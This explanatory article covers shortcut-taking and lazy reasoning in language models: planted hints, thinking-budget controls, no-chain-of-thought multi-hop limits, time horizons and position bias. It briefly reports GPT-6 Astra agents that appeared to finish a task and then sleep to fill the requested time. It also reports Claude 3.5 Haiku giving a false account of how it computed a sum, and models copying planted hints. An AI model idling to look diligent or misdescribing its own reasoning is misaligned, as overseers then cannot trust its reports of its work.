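# Lazy reasoning in language models: shallow cues, short thinking and what they say about reasoning ability

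## What lazy reasoning is, and what limits a model's thinking

Lazy reasoning in a language model means using a shortcut to answer a question that calls for working the answer out. "Lazy" describes the model's behaviour and implies no motive. Researchers study this behaviour because they can't tell from a test score whether the model worked out its answers or used shortcuts, and because a shortcut often gives a wrong answer when the question changes slightly.

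Suppose a coat costs 150 dollars, and a shop takes 20% off, then a further 10% off the reduced price. A model is asked whether the buyer pays (A) 105, (B) 120, (C) 108 or (D) 135 dollars. It can calculate that 150 less 20% is 120, and 120 less 10% is 108, so the answer is C. If the prompt also says "A famous professor thinks the solution is option C", which is the example of a hint in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), the model can copy the letter without doing any arithmetic. Both methods give the correct answer, so only changing the hint can show which one the model used. If the professor favours A instead, calculation still gives C, but copying gives A.

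The professor's opinion is a cue, a feature of the prompt that can suggest an answer even if the model hasn't solved the problem. "Pick what the professor picks" is a shortcut, a rule that goes from the cue to an answer and skips the steps the problem needs. A cue can also be an option's place in the list, a familiar phrase, or a number in the problem. The same study trained models on arithmetic modulo 38, where only the remainder after division by 38 counts. For a few values of one number, the result was very often 0, so a model could write 0 without working out the middle step. The models skipped steps more often on those problems.

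The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions. This definition is based on results, so it differs slightly from the idea of skipping steps, though the two mostly cover the same cases.

### Tokens, forward passes and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, the network runs once over all the text so far, which is called a forward pass. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of work it can do. The model then adds the new token to the text and runs again.

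A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. Writing helps because each extra token brings another forward pass, and later passes can read what earlier ones produced. In the coat problem, a model that has written "120" only has to apply the second discount. A model that answers directly, with no chain of thought, has to work out both discounts in the forward passes before the answer letter.

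Reasoning models are models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Harnessing the Reasoning Economy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method as reinforcement learning: the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, which is often given just for a correct final answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its reasoning models can use a few hundred tokens to think about an easy problem and tens of thousands for a hard one. Customers pay for those tokens but cannot read them.

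### "Time" means computation

A language model has no internal clock and can only infer time from context, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *AgentTime*. It uses computation to work on a problem, and tokens are a convenient unit for measuring that computation.

When a model generates tokens at a steady speed, token counts convert easily to time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calculates elapsed time as the number of tokens multiplied by the seconds each token takes. In one of its simulations, 500 tokens of reasoning take five seconds. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses the same conversion in a test of fast decisions. Its "Token Clock" delays an action by n/(B × f) simulated seconds, where n is the number of tokens generated, B is the number of tokens that fit between two observations, and f is the number of observations per second. With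 B at 100 and f at 2, a deliberation of 600 tokens takes three simulated seconds, however fast the hardware is. So when an experiment gives a model "less time", it nearly always gives it fewer tokens.

Models are bad at converting between the two scales. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four model families on 68 tasks and found that they overestimated how long their own work would take by a factor of four to seven. Newer systems vary a good deal. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work on each of 222 tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.9, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 1.2. When asked to work sixteen times as long on the same task, Fable worked 1.9 times as long and Astra 12.1 times.

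Astra's punctuality is weak evidence of an inner sense of time, because the agents could check a clock. It is even weaker evidence of sustained thought, because in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then slept.

### Five ways to limit thinking

The most drastic limit is to allow no chain of thought. With an open model, an experimenter can write an empty thinking section into the prompt, so that the model goes straight to its answer. *D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Qwen3 models. With a commercial model, the experimenter depends on the settings the company offers, and companies are removing the option to turn reasoning off from their top models. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a request for no reasoning, and Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists thinking as always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The closest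 available option for these models is the lowest effort setting, at which they may still think.

A thinking budget is a softer limit. AWS's *Extended thinking* describes it as "the maximum number of tokens Claude is allowed to use" for its internal reasoning. Realised thinking, the number of tokens the model actually uses, may be well below that maximum. This control is also being phased out. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* notes that Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 return an error when a request sets a thinking budget.

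Its replacement is the effort setting, a level such as low, medium or high. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort the model still thinks about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at a higher level. The setting also affects the length of tool calls and, on some models, of the reply. Levels are not equivalent across models, and Anthropic warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5. Comparing two models "at low effort" therefore does not compare them at equal computation, so a careful study reports the tokens used.

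Truncation means stopping a model's chain of thought partway and asking for the answer at once. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced a common method, budget forcing, in *s1*. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the steps. When the model passes the token limit, the program inserts the marker that ends the thinking section, and the model answers with whatever it has worked out so far. The program can also lengthen the reasoning. If the model is about to stop early, the program suppresses the marker and appends "Wait", so the model continues. This raised the s1 model's score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 50% to 57%.

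Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a cap on total output as a hard cutoff that doesn't change how much thinking the model allocates. A model that reaches the cap while still thinking returns a cut-off answer or an empty one. If an experimenter marks the empty answers wrong, those marks measure how often the model ran out of tokens and indicate little about what it would have answered.

The mildest way to limit a model's thinking is just to tell it to hurry. Wang, Bai and colleagues added lines such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to 2,017 questions and tested six open models. The prompts cut tokens by an average of 10.6% on OpenbookQA (common sense), 8.4% on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 5.5% on GPQA (graduate-level science). Accuracy barely changed on the two easier sets. On GPQA it rose for most models, and the researchers suggest that urgency led models to reason more efficiently.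 But in their own results, a distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 33.8% to 38.0% while it wrote only 0.8% fewer tokens, so writing less can hardly explain that gain.

Telling a model to hurry is different from telling it not to think. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives "Answer directly without deliberating." as an instruction that suppresses thinking, and warns that such steering may lower quality on tasks that benefit from reasoning. Models can also think less without being told to. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a long stretch of other text in the prompt shortened the reasoning on olympiad-style problems.

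### Three explanations of a quick answer

Suppose a model reads the coat question and immediately returns a letter. It may have taken a shortcut, either by adding the two discounts and taking 30% off, which gives 105 dollars (option A), or by copying the professor's answer, C. It may have started correctly but stopped after the first discount, which gives 120 dollars (option B). Or it may have applied both discounts inside the network and written down only the result. An answer of A or B therefore suggests which mistake the model made, but C could come from either copying or calculating.

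Shortcuts of the first sort are common in questions that need several facts or steps in sequence. When the steps are facts to look up, researchers call the question multi-hop. In an Olympics example from Song and colleagues, the intermediate fact is Japan, but a model may skip it and still give the right answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, reports a cruder shortcut in arithmetic done without written steps. Models often ignore the order of the terms even where it matters, so that 3 − 7 and 7 − 3 would give the same result.

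Models can also compute without writing out the steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") while other parts handled the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. The paper classifies this as a shortcut. That seems too harsh for the computation itself, which used both numbers and gave the right answer, although the model's explanation of it was false.

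Experiments can partly distinguish between a model that used a shallow cue, one that computed the answer internally, and one that stopped before finishing. If the answer changes when only the cue changes, the model was using the cue. If the model writes no text but its answer still changes correctly with the numbers, on problems where the obvious shortcuts fail, it is computing internally. Unfinished work is the hardest to identify, because more tokens should let a model finish but also give a model that took a shortcut the chance to drop it. An improvement with longer thinking is therefore consistent with either explanation.

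### Measuring how far a cue decides the answers

The basic measurement compares accuracy when the cue marks the right option with accuracy when it marks a wrong one. In an invented example, a model solves 60% of a set of four-option questions. On the other 40%, it follows the cue half the time and otherwise guesses evenly among the four options.

| Condition | Solved | Right by following the cue | Right by luck | Accuracy |
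|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Cue marks the right option | 60% | 20% | 5% | 85% |
| Cue marks a wrong option | 60% | 0% | 5% | 65% |

Solved questions and lucky guesses add the same amount to the last two rows, so subtracting one row from the other cancels them and leaves a gap of 20 points. This gap is the cue-driven share, the share of all answers that the cue determines. It equals u × g, where u is the share of questions the model cannot solve (0.4) and g is how often it follows the cue on those questions (0.5).

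A helpful cue raises accuracy by 15 points, from 70% to 85%, but a misleading one lowers it by only 5, to 65%, because most of the model's guesses would have been wrong anyway. A study that plants only wrong hints would therefore measure 5 points of a 20-point effect, or a quarter of it.

The run without a cue is still useful because it lets us calculate u. The model misses 30% of the questions, and uniform guessing misses three quarters of the unsolved ones, so 40% are unsolved. Dividing 0.2 by 0.4 then gives g = 0.5. Without g, the product can mislead. A stronger model that can't solve only 10% of questions, but follows the cue on 90% of those, has a gap of 9 points. It looks less dependent on cues than the first model, even though it follows them more often when it can't solve a question.

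The formula assumes that a cue never makes a model miss a question it would otherwise have solved. If a wrong hint did this on one in ten of those questions, accuracy in the last row would drop to 59% and the gap would grow to 26 points. With four options and even guessing, a sign of this is that wrong hints lower accuracy by more than a third of the amount that correct hints raise it. The gap also measures only the effect of the cue that the experimenter varied, so questions a model gets right by some other shortcut still count as solved.

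### Other uses of "lazy"

Researchers do not use the word "lazy" consistently. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) applies it to models that pick up shortcuts from worked examples in the prompt. The researchers inserted a trigger, such as the word "movie", into the examples that carried one label, say positive reviews. They then put the same trigger into test items with a different label, so that a model relying on it would answer wrongly, and accuracy fell. This is lazy reasoning in the sense of using a cue as a shortcut, though here the experimenters taught the model the cue within the prompt.

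In *D-CORE*, Xu and colleagues use "Lazy Reasoning" to mean nearly the reverse, a long chain of thought that makes no progress on the task. They sorted Qwen3-8B's reasoning into types and found that in multi-turn tool-use tasks, the model reflected a great deal but did very little to break the task into parts. For example, when a user asked for a travel budget equivalent to 50,000 RMB, the model wrote several times in its reasoning that it must first convert the sum to dollars. It then issued the conversion and budget commands together, with a placeholder where the converted amount should have gone. They found such reasoning behind both right and wrong answers.

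Wang, Wang and colleagues use other terms for related failures. "Fake thinking" imitates the form of reasoning without its substance, and is close to what Xu and colleagues describe. "Underthinking" is giving up too early on a hard problem, which is a form of unfinished computation. Fake thinking would use many tokens and underthinking few, so the length of a chain of thought is a poor test of whether a model worked the problem out.

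## How much a model can work out without writing anything

A model that answers directly can still do several steps of work inside the network, but the steps have to fit into a fixed number of layers. Almost all language models are transformers, which pass every token up through the same stack of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. Each layer updates this list using the hidden states of that token and the ones before it. A layer can only use what the layers below it have produced, so if a result first appears at layer 30 of 40, only ten layers are left to use it. But the model can write the result down, which feeds it back in at the bottom of the stack, where all 40 layers can work on it.

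A model might be asked which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The Eiffel Tower is in France, the capital of France is Paris, "Paris" has five letters, and element number 5 is boron. If the model answers directly, it has to complete all four steps in order during a single pass through its layers.

### What theorists have proved

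The formal results concern problems whose inputs can be any length n. The network's number of layers stays fixed as n grows, and the numbers inside it may have roughly log n bits of precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what such a network could compute if its weights were ideal. Without a chain of thought, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems using gates that compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes, with a width that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

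With enough written tokens, the class grows to PTIME, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can solve | Type of attention assumed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Softmax or averaging |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | Softmax |
| Proportional to n | All linear-time problems, and nothing beyond quadratic time | Averaging |
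| Polynomial in n | Exactly PTIME | Averaging |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute | Softmax |

Attention is how a layer combines information from different tokens. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight. Averaging attention is a simplified version that uses only the tokens with the highest score, so the PTIME result is about an idealised model.

The proof for direct answers replaces each layer with a small circuit and stacks these circuits. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the combined circuit. For long chains of thought, the proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The network can't store the tape, so it writes down each move as a token. At every step it adds up the past moves to find its current position on the tape, looks for the last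 time it was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then.

According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the number of sequential steps a model can take without a chain of thought is at most its depth, and writing T tokens raises that number to T. Deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected is a standard example of a problem that seems to need many steps, because the obvious method follows the links one after another. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that a transformer of fixed depth can't do this directly for networks of every size. Adding up a long list of numbers is in TC⁰, because a circuit can combine the numbers in parallel, even though a person would add them one at a time.

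These results leave open the possibility that TC⁰ equals PTIME, which few theorists expect but nobody had ruled out by August 2026. The limits also apply to inputs that grow without bound, so they don't show whether a model with 100 layers can handle the four steps to boron. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) cautions that its proofs don't cover learning, so a network that could in principle use its written steps well may never learn to. Researchers have to look inside trained models or test them to find out what they do.

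### Facts retrieved too late

In 2024, *Hopping Too Late* examined how models answer two-step questions. It found that the lower layers usually computed the intermediate fact, and the upper layers then used it to find the answer. A model could fail because the intermediate fact emerged at a layer above the ones that held the next fact.

In the boron question, suppose a 40-layer model can recall capitals only in layers 10 to 20. If it identifies France by layer 8, it can then recall Paris. If it identifies France only at layer 25, it has already passed the layers that recall capitals, and the second step fails even though the model stores every fact in the chain. The last step is the most vulnerable, since the model has to work out "five" before it reaches the layers that store the table of elements. A model therefore needs enough layers, with the right knowledge either stored in the right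 order or repeated at several depths.

The researchers tested this by taking a hidden state from a later layer and feeding it back into an earlier one, which they called back-patching. The model then often produced the answer it had missed. In our example, this would mean taking "France" from layer 25 and putting it in at layer 5. This is good evidence that the model had the facts but reached them too late, at least in the fairly small models of that time, such as Llama 3 8B.

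### Other ways to reach boron

A right answer doesn't prove that a model took all four steps. The Eiffel Tower is so closely associated with Paris that a model can skip France. It could also get five by counting the letters in "Tower" instead of "Paris". Or it might have seen a similar puzzle in training and remembered that the answer was boron.

Changing the landmark to La Scala, the opera house in Milan, makes some of these routes give different answers. A model that goes straight from the landmark to its city counts the five letters in "Milan" and again answers boron. The full chain goes from La Scala to Italy to its capital, Rome, which has four letters and gives beryllium.

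One way to block such shortcuts is to filter questions about real facts, as Yang, Kassner and colleagues did in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly without working out the year if her name often appeared with "United States" in its training data, or if it guessed a country that often hosts the Games. The team therefore removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

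The other way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then tested whether the models could combine them. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was invented and the other real. These successes show real two-step reasoning, because no shortcut could exist for the invented part. The failures are harder to interpret, because a fact learned in a brief round of extra training may be stored differently from one that appeared thousands of times in the training data. The test may therefore underestimate what models can do with ordinary knowledge.

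### Steps in sequence and steps side by side

By early 2026, results for ordinary knowledge had changed. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that combine real but unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided descriptions that are almost names. For example, "17th US president" is so often used to introduce Andrew Johnson that a model hardly needs to work out who is meant.

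OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5, so progress was uneven. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because Google provides no way to turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt tried to prevent it by writing the start of the model's reply himself, and he marked a reply wrong if it came back with any reasoning. He couldn't rule out that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it.

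Two of Greenblatt's other tests show how much an extra step can lower accuracy. When models had to add two recalled numbers, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and Opus 4.5 85.7%. When they also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, the scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%. A model can recall the two numbers at the same time, but it needs their sum before it can identify the element. Adding several recalled facts was also easier than following a chain of the same length, though by less than he expected.

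Arithmetic helps explain why working in parallel takes fewer layers than working in sequence. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by applying partial rules at the same time, and two such rules can be enough for this sum. If one puts the total somewhere in the nineties and another requires it to end in 5, only 95 fits both. Neither rule depends on the other's result, so together they need few layers. A chain of lookups can't be split up this way, because the model has to identify the country before it can look up the capital.

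Performance also depends on where the facts come from, not just on the number of layers. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 the facts in tables within the prompt, so that it only had to match entries rather than recall anything. With the problem repeated several times, it completed two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. The same model answered fewer than 31% of two-hop questions correctly from memory. It evidently has enough layers for three easy lookups in a row. Recalling a fact probably takes more layers than matching an entry in a table, or happens only in certain layers, as the 2024 work suggested.

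Meaningless filler tokens can also help. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. The filler gives the network more hidden states to work on, but because it is fixed in advance, it can't carry a result from a later layer back to the first. The model has the same number of layers but can do more computation in parallel at each one. It may use this to try the same lookup at several positions, though the scores alone can't confirm that.

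### Measuring direct answers in human minutes

The number of hops is a narrow measure, since few real tasks are chains of trivia questions. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff instead estimated how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can do without a chain of thought. Their suite, Think Fast, has 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, knowledge, puzzles and other areas. They ran it on 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and used prompts and strict answer formats to prevent reasoning before the answer.

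The human time for a question is the average time a person takes with a calculator, pencil and paper, but no language model. The researchers had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the time, after showing it examples of real human times. They then fitted a curve for each model:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a ln t + b))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and a is negative because longer tasks are harder. The model's 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p = 1/2, so ln t = −b/a.

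GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, with a 95% interval from less than one minute to 62 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 373 days (interval 167 to 691), while the horizon for software tasks done with a chain of thought doubled about every 182 days. The two grew at similar rates until GPT-4 and then diverged. Ward and colleagues attribute the divergence to written reasoning, which they say produced most of the later gains.

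They also measured difficulty without using human times, by counting the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, used in any correct answer to each question across eight attempts. On this scale GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days. The two scales are very different, so their agreement is some evidence that the growth is real, though the second leaves out every question that o3-mini never solved.

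Critics object that many of the human times are a language model's guesses. Counting only benchmarks with measured times barely changes the doubling time, at 349 days, but the interval then runs from 166 to 1,883 days, which is too wide to support much of a forecast.

The other objection is that a few benchmarks have a lot of influence. The headline estimate uses only tasks with very short answers, to stop models from reasoning in the answer. Only one of those benchmarks, where the model has to spot sabotage in records of another AI system's actions, contained tasks of over half an hour. Success should fall as tasks get longer, but Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks of under a minute and of about an hour, and poorly on tasks of five minutes. The researchers tested the influence of each benchmark by removing them one at a time. The sabotage benchmarks had a strong effect, but the doubling time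 stayed roughly the same. The trend is therefore more reliable than the estimate for any single model, such as the three-minute figure.

The three-minute horizon is also easy to misread, because it measures how hard the questions are for people, and the model may answer them in a quite different way. Some of the questions test factual recall, where a person may struggle for minutes over something the model remembers.

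### GPT-6 Astra

Extending the trend gave a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028. Researchers ran GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on 37 of the benchmarks and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

That estimate is rough because Astra had nearly saturated the suite, scoring 98% or more on ten benchmarks, against four for GPT-5.5. On the short-answer tasks, its fitted 50% horizon was two and a half hours and its 80% horizon was one minute, so a task had to be 150 times shorter for Astra's chance of success to rise from 50% to 80%. When the curve is that flat, a small change in the scores changes the horizon a lot, and the 95% interval had no upper limit.

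To stabilize the fit, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks that no longer distinguished between questions gave nine minutes instead. Critics reasonably objected to the imaginary zeros, since Astra's results on the longest real tasks did not suggest that it would fail every two-hour task. The researchers argued that Astra does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail longer ones of the same kind. Varying the number and length of the imaginary tasks moved the middle estimate between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours.

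The individual scores are more informative than the combined figure. Without a chain of thought, Astra scored 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, compared with 1%. But it solved only 31% of the sudoku tasks, compared with GPT-5.5's 25%, and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which combine a number grid with arithmetic. In both sudoku and KenKen, each number a solver fills in tends to depend on earlier ones, which makes the puzzles very hard to answer directly.

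The jump made some people suspect that the test questions had been in Astra's training data, so one researcher wrote 24 new prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 samples from each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

One family of questions ends the same way as the boron example. The model has to identify the inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Some versions start further back and so require more steps.

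| The question starts from | Steps needed | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital itself | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The river it stands on | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Another city on that river | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| A person born in that other city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Sol was already unreliable at three steps, while Astra still answered correctly more than half the time at five. With 50 samples each, the difference between Astra's 70% and 62% could be chance, but the fall to 20% is probably real. The researcher estimated Astra's limit at four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. The questions were new, so Astra probably hadn't memorised the answers, but it could still have used some other shortcut. Running one prompt 50 times also shows only how reliably a model answers that question, not how well it would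 do on 50 different ones.

These results also show that the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of how many sequential steps it takes. Someone who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes, but Astra often got them wrong, even though its time horizon is supposedly 15 minutes or more. Astra can do long tasks without writing anything when much of the work can be done in parallel or when training has taught it a shortcut, but neither applies to a long chain of rare facts.

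### Looped layers

Astra may have improved because it runs through its layers more than once. In a looped transformer, the hidden states from the top of the stack go back in at the bottom within the same forward pass. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, has 22 layers and runs through them twice, so it does 44 layers' worth of sequential work while storing the weights of only 22.

Looping could help with multi-hop questions more than the extra depth suggests. If "France" emerges too late in the first pass, the loop returns it to the bottom, and it reaches the layers that retrieve capitals in the second pass. Back-patching did the same thing manually. A loop can also carry more information than writing, because it returns the whole hidden state to the bottom, whereas a written token passes on only one word or part of a word.

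It's not certain that Astra has loops. A press report two days before the release said it does, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would fit either a stack that runs twice or an ordinary stack with up to twice as many layers. OpenAI explains the stronger direct answers by saying that Astra is a more capable model generally. The researcher who wrote the 24 prompts found this unsatisfying, because they thought something specific must let the network fit in more lookups. They considered loops a good candidate, even if the depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

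Others think better training methods and data account for most of Astra's progress. Experiments on looped models partly support both views. Loops barely changed how much knowledge the models stored but improved their multi-step mathematics, as one would expect if loops helped with chains of lookups. In a compute-matched comparison, however, looped models needed only about 7 to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. A gain of that size can't explain Astra's improvement, though measuring overall prediction could easily hide a larger gain on multi-hop questions. Settling the question would require training two versions of a large model on the same data, one looped and one not, and testing both on the same chains.

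Even if Astra does loop, the formal limit on direct answers still applies, because two passes through a fixed stack amount to a fixed number of layers. Only a model that looped more times on longer problems would avoid this limit.

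## Cues from the answer list: position and the content of the options

A multiple-choice question contains cues that an open question doesn't. A model may tend to choose whichever option comes first or last. The content of the options can also reveal the answer, even if the model ignores the question. The coat problem from earlier offered 105, 120, 108 and 135 dollars. A model that tends to choose the first option would answer 105. A model that compared the four prices could find that 108 is both 90% of 120 and 80% of 135, and infer that it is probably the price after two discounts. These cues can occur in an ordinary test without anyone planting them, unlike a hint that names an option.

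### How researchers measure position bias

Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place in the list. Researchers measure it by changing only the order of the options. They quantify the bias in several ways, which don't always agree.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the right answer in the same position throughout each run, always option A in one run, always B in the next, and so on. They report the spread, the highest accuracy across these runs minus the lowest. A model that always chose A would have a spread of 100 points.

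Another method counts how often a model picks each position. If the right answers fall evenly across the positions, an unbiased model should pick each about equally often. *MM-MoralBench* (2024), a test of moral judgement for models that read images, turns the counts into a Position Bias Score:

PBS = ½ Σ |pᵢ − 1/N| / (1 − 1/N)

Here N is the number of options and pᵢ is the share of answers that went to position i. The score is 0 if the model picks every position equally often and 1 if it always picks the same one. A model that picks A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% each scores 0.2. Wang (2026) uses a different score with the same name in *More Thinking, More Bias*, so its values can't be compared with these.

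A third method counts how many answers change when the order of the options changes. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) calls this permutation sensitivity and treats it as broader than position bias. A model can change its answers often without favouring any position overall. For example, it might lean towards A in history and D in chemistry. Models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so some answers would change even if the same prompt were run twice, and these need to be subtracted from the count before it is informative.

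### Why the bias shows when the model is unsure

The position of an option is unrelated to whether it is right, so a model that can solve the question doesn't need to use position. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of four-option questions, and on the rest it picks A 40% of the time and each other letter 20%. It scores 76% if the right answer is always A and 68% if it is never A, a spread of eight points. A stronger model that solves 95% of the questions and guesses the same way on the rest has a spread of one point.

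The *MM-MoralBench* score falls in the same way, from 0.08 for the weaker model to 0.01 for the stronger one. As with the cue-driven share, a low score can mean that a model has no position habit or only that it had few chances to show one.

*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on questions from five of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad exam, using every possible order of the answer options. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. The leading models score above that range on standard MMLU, and Tamba concludes that failing to detect bias there does not show that they are unbiased, because the bias can't be measured at those scores.

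At the lower end, his result differs from the simple calculation, which predicts more bias as accuracy falls. Tamba suggests that the general strain of processing hard questions masks the signal. The sample may also have been too small to detect it, because 24,000 calls, with 24 orders per question, come to about 50 questions for each model and subject.

### Does longer thinking increase position bias?

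In *More Thinking, More Bias*, Wang found that longer chains of thought went with more position bias, although position should matter less if a model solves more questions when it thinks for longer. He tested 13 configurations on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and GPQA, and compared the length of the chain of thought with the Position Bias Score. With accuracy held constant, the partial correlations between the two were 0.11 to 0.41. Squaring these figures shows that length accounts for about 1% to 17% of the variation in bias that accuracy does not explain.

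DeepSeek-R1, the largest model in the study at 671 billion parameters, had a position bias score of only 0.019 overall, but 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the longest chains of thought. The overall score alone would make the model look almost free of position bias.

The difficulty of the question could also explain why bias rises with the length of thinking. A model thinks for longer on a hard question and is also more likely to guess, so length and bias would rise together even if the extra thinking did no harm.

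Controlling for accuracy solves only part of this problem, because accuracy is a rough proxy for the model's uncertainty, which is what needs to be held constant. A model with a firm misconception may produce a short chain of thought and give the same wrong answer however the options are ordered. A model with no basis for choosing may produce a long chain and then pick A. Accuracy is low in both cases, but only the second, with the longer chain, involves position bias.

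Position bias could also cause longer chains of thought. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, argue that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they read a question, and tend to reflect far more than they need to when their later reasoning conflicts with it. If an option's position influenced that guess, the bias would precede the long chain of thought and cause it.

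*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their numerical estimates, found the opposite correlation. In most of the models it tested, longer reasoning went with less bias. The researchers also advise against concluding that length reduced the bias, because the models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on their disfavoured side of a threshold.

Wang's truncation test is better evidence because it intervenes in the reasoning. When he cut R1-Qwen-7B's chains of thought at later points, the share of answers that shifted to the model's preferred positions rose from 16% to 32%, as we would expect if bias built up during reasoning.

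Still, only long chains can be cut late, so unless the same questions appear at every cutting point, the later cuts will come mostly from harder questions and difficulty will again confound the comparison. Some answers that change at random will also land on a preferred position, so the 32% needs to be compared with the rate expected from random changes. A cleaner experiment would have the model answer the same questions with different amounts of thinking. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) did this for other cognitive biases and found that none reliably declined with more thinking.

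Wang's results suggest that position bias is concentrated in the cases where a model thinks longest, and that a good average can hide it. They don't yet show that a model would have been less biased if it had stopped thinking sooner.

### Two studies of exams that found less bias

Li and colleagues ran eight models on all of MMLU, with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step". All the models had their built-in thinking mode off. This table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the right answer.

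| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

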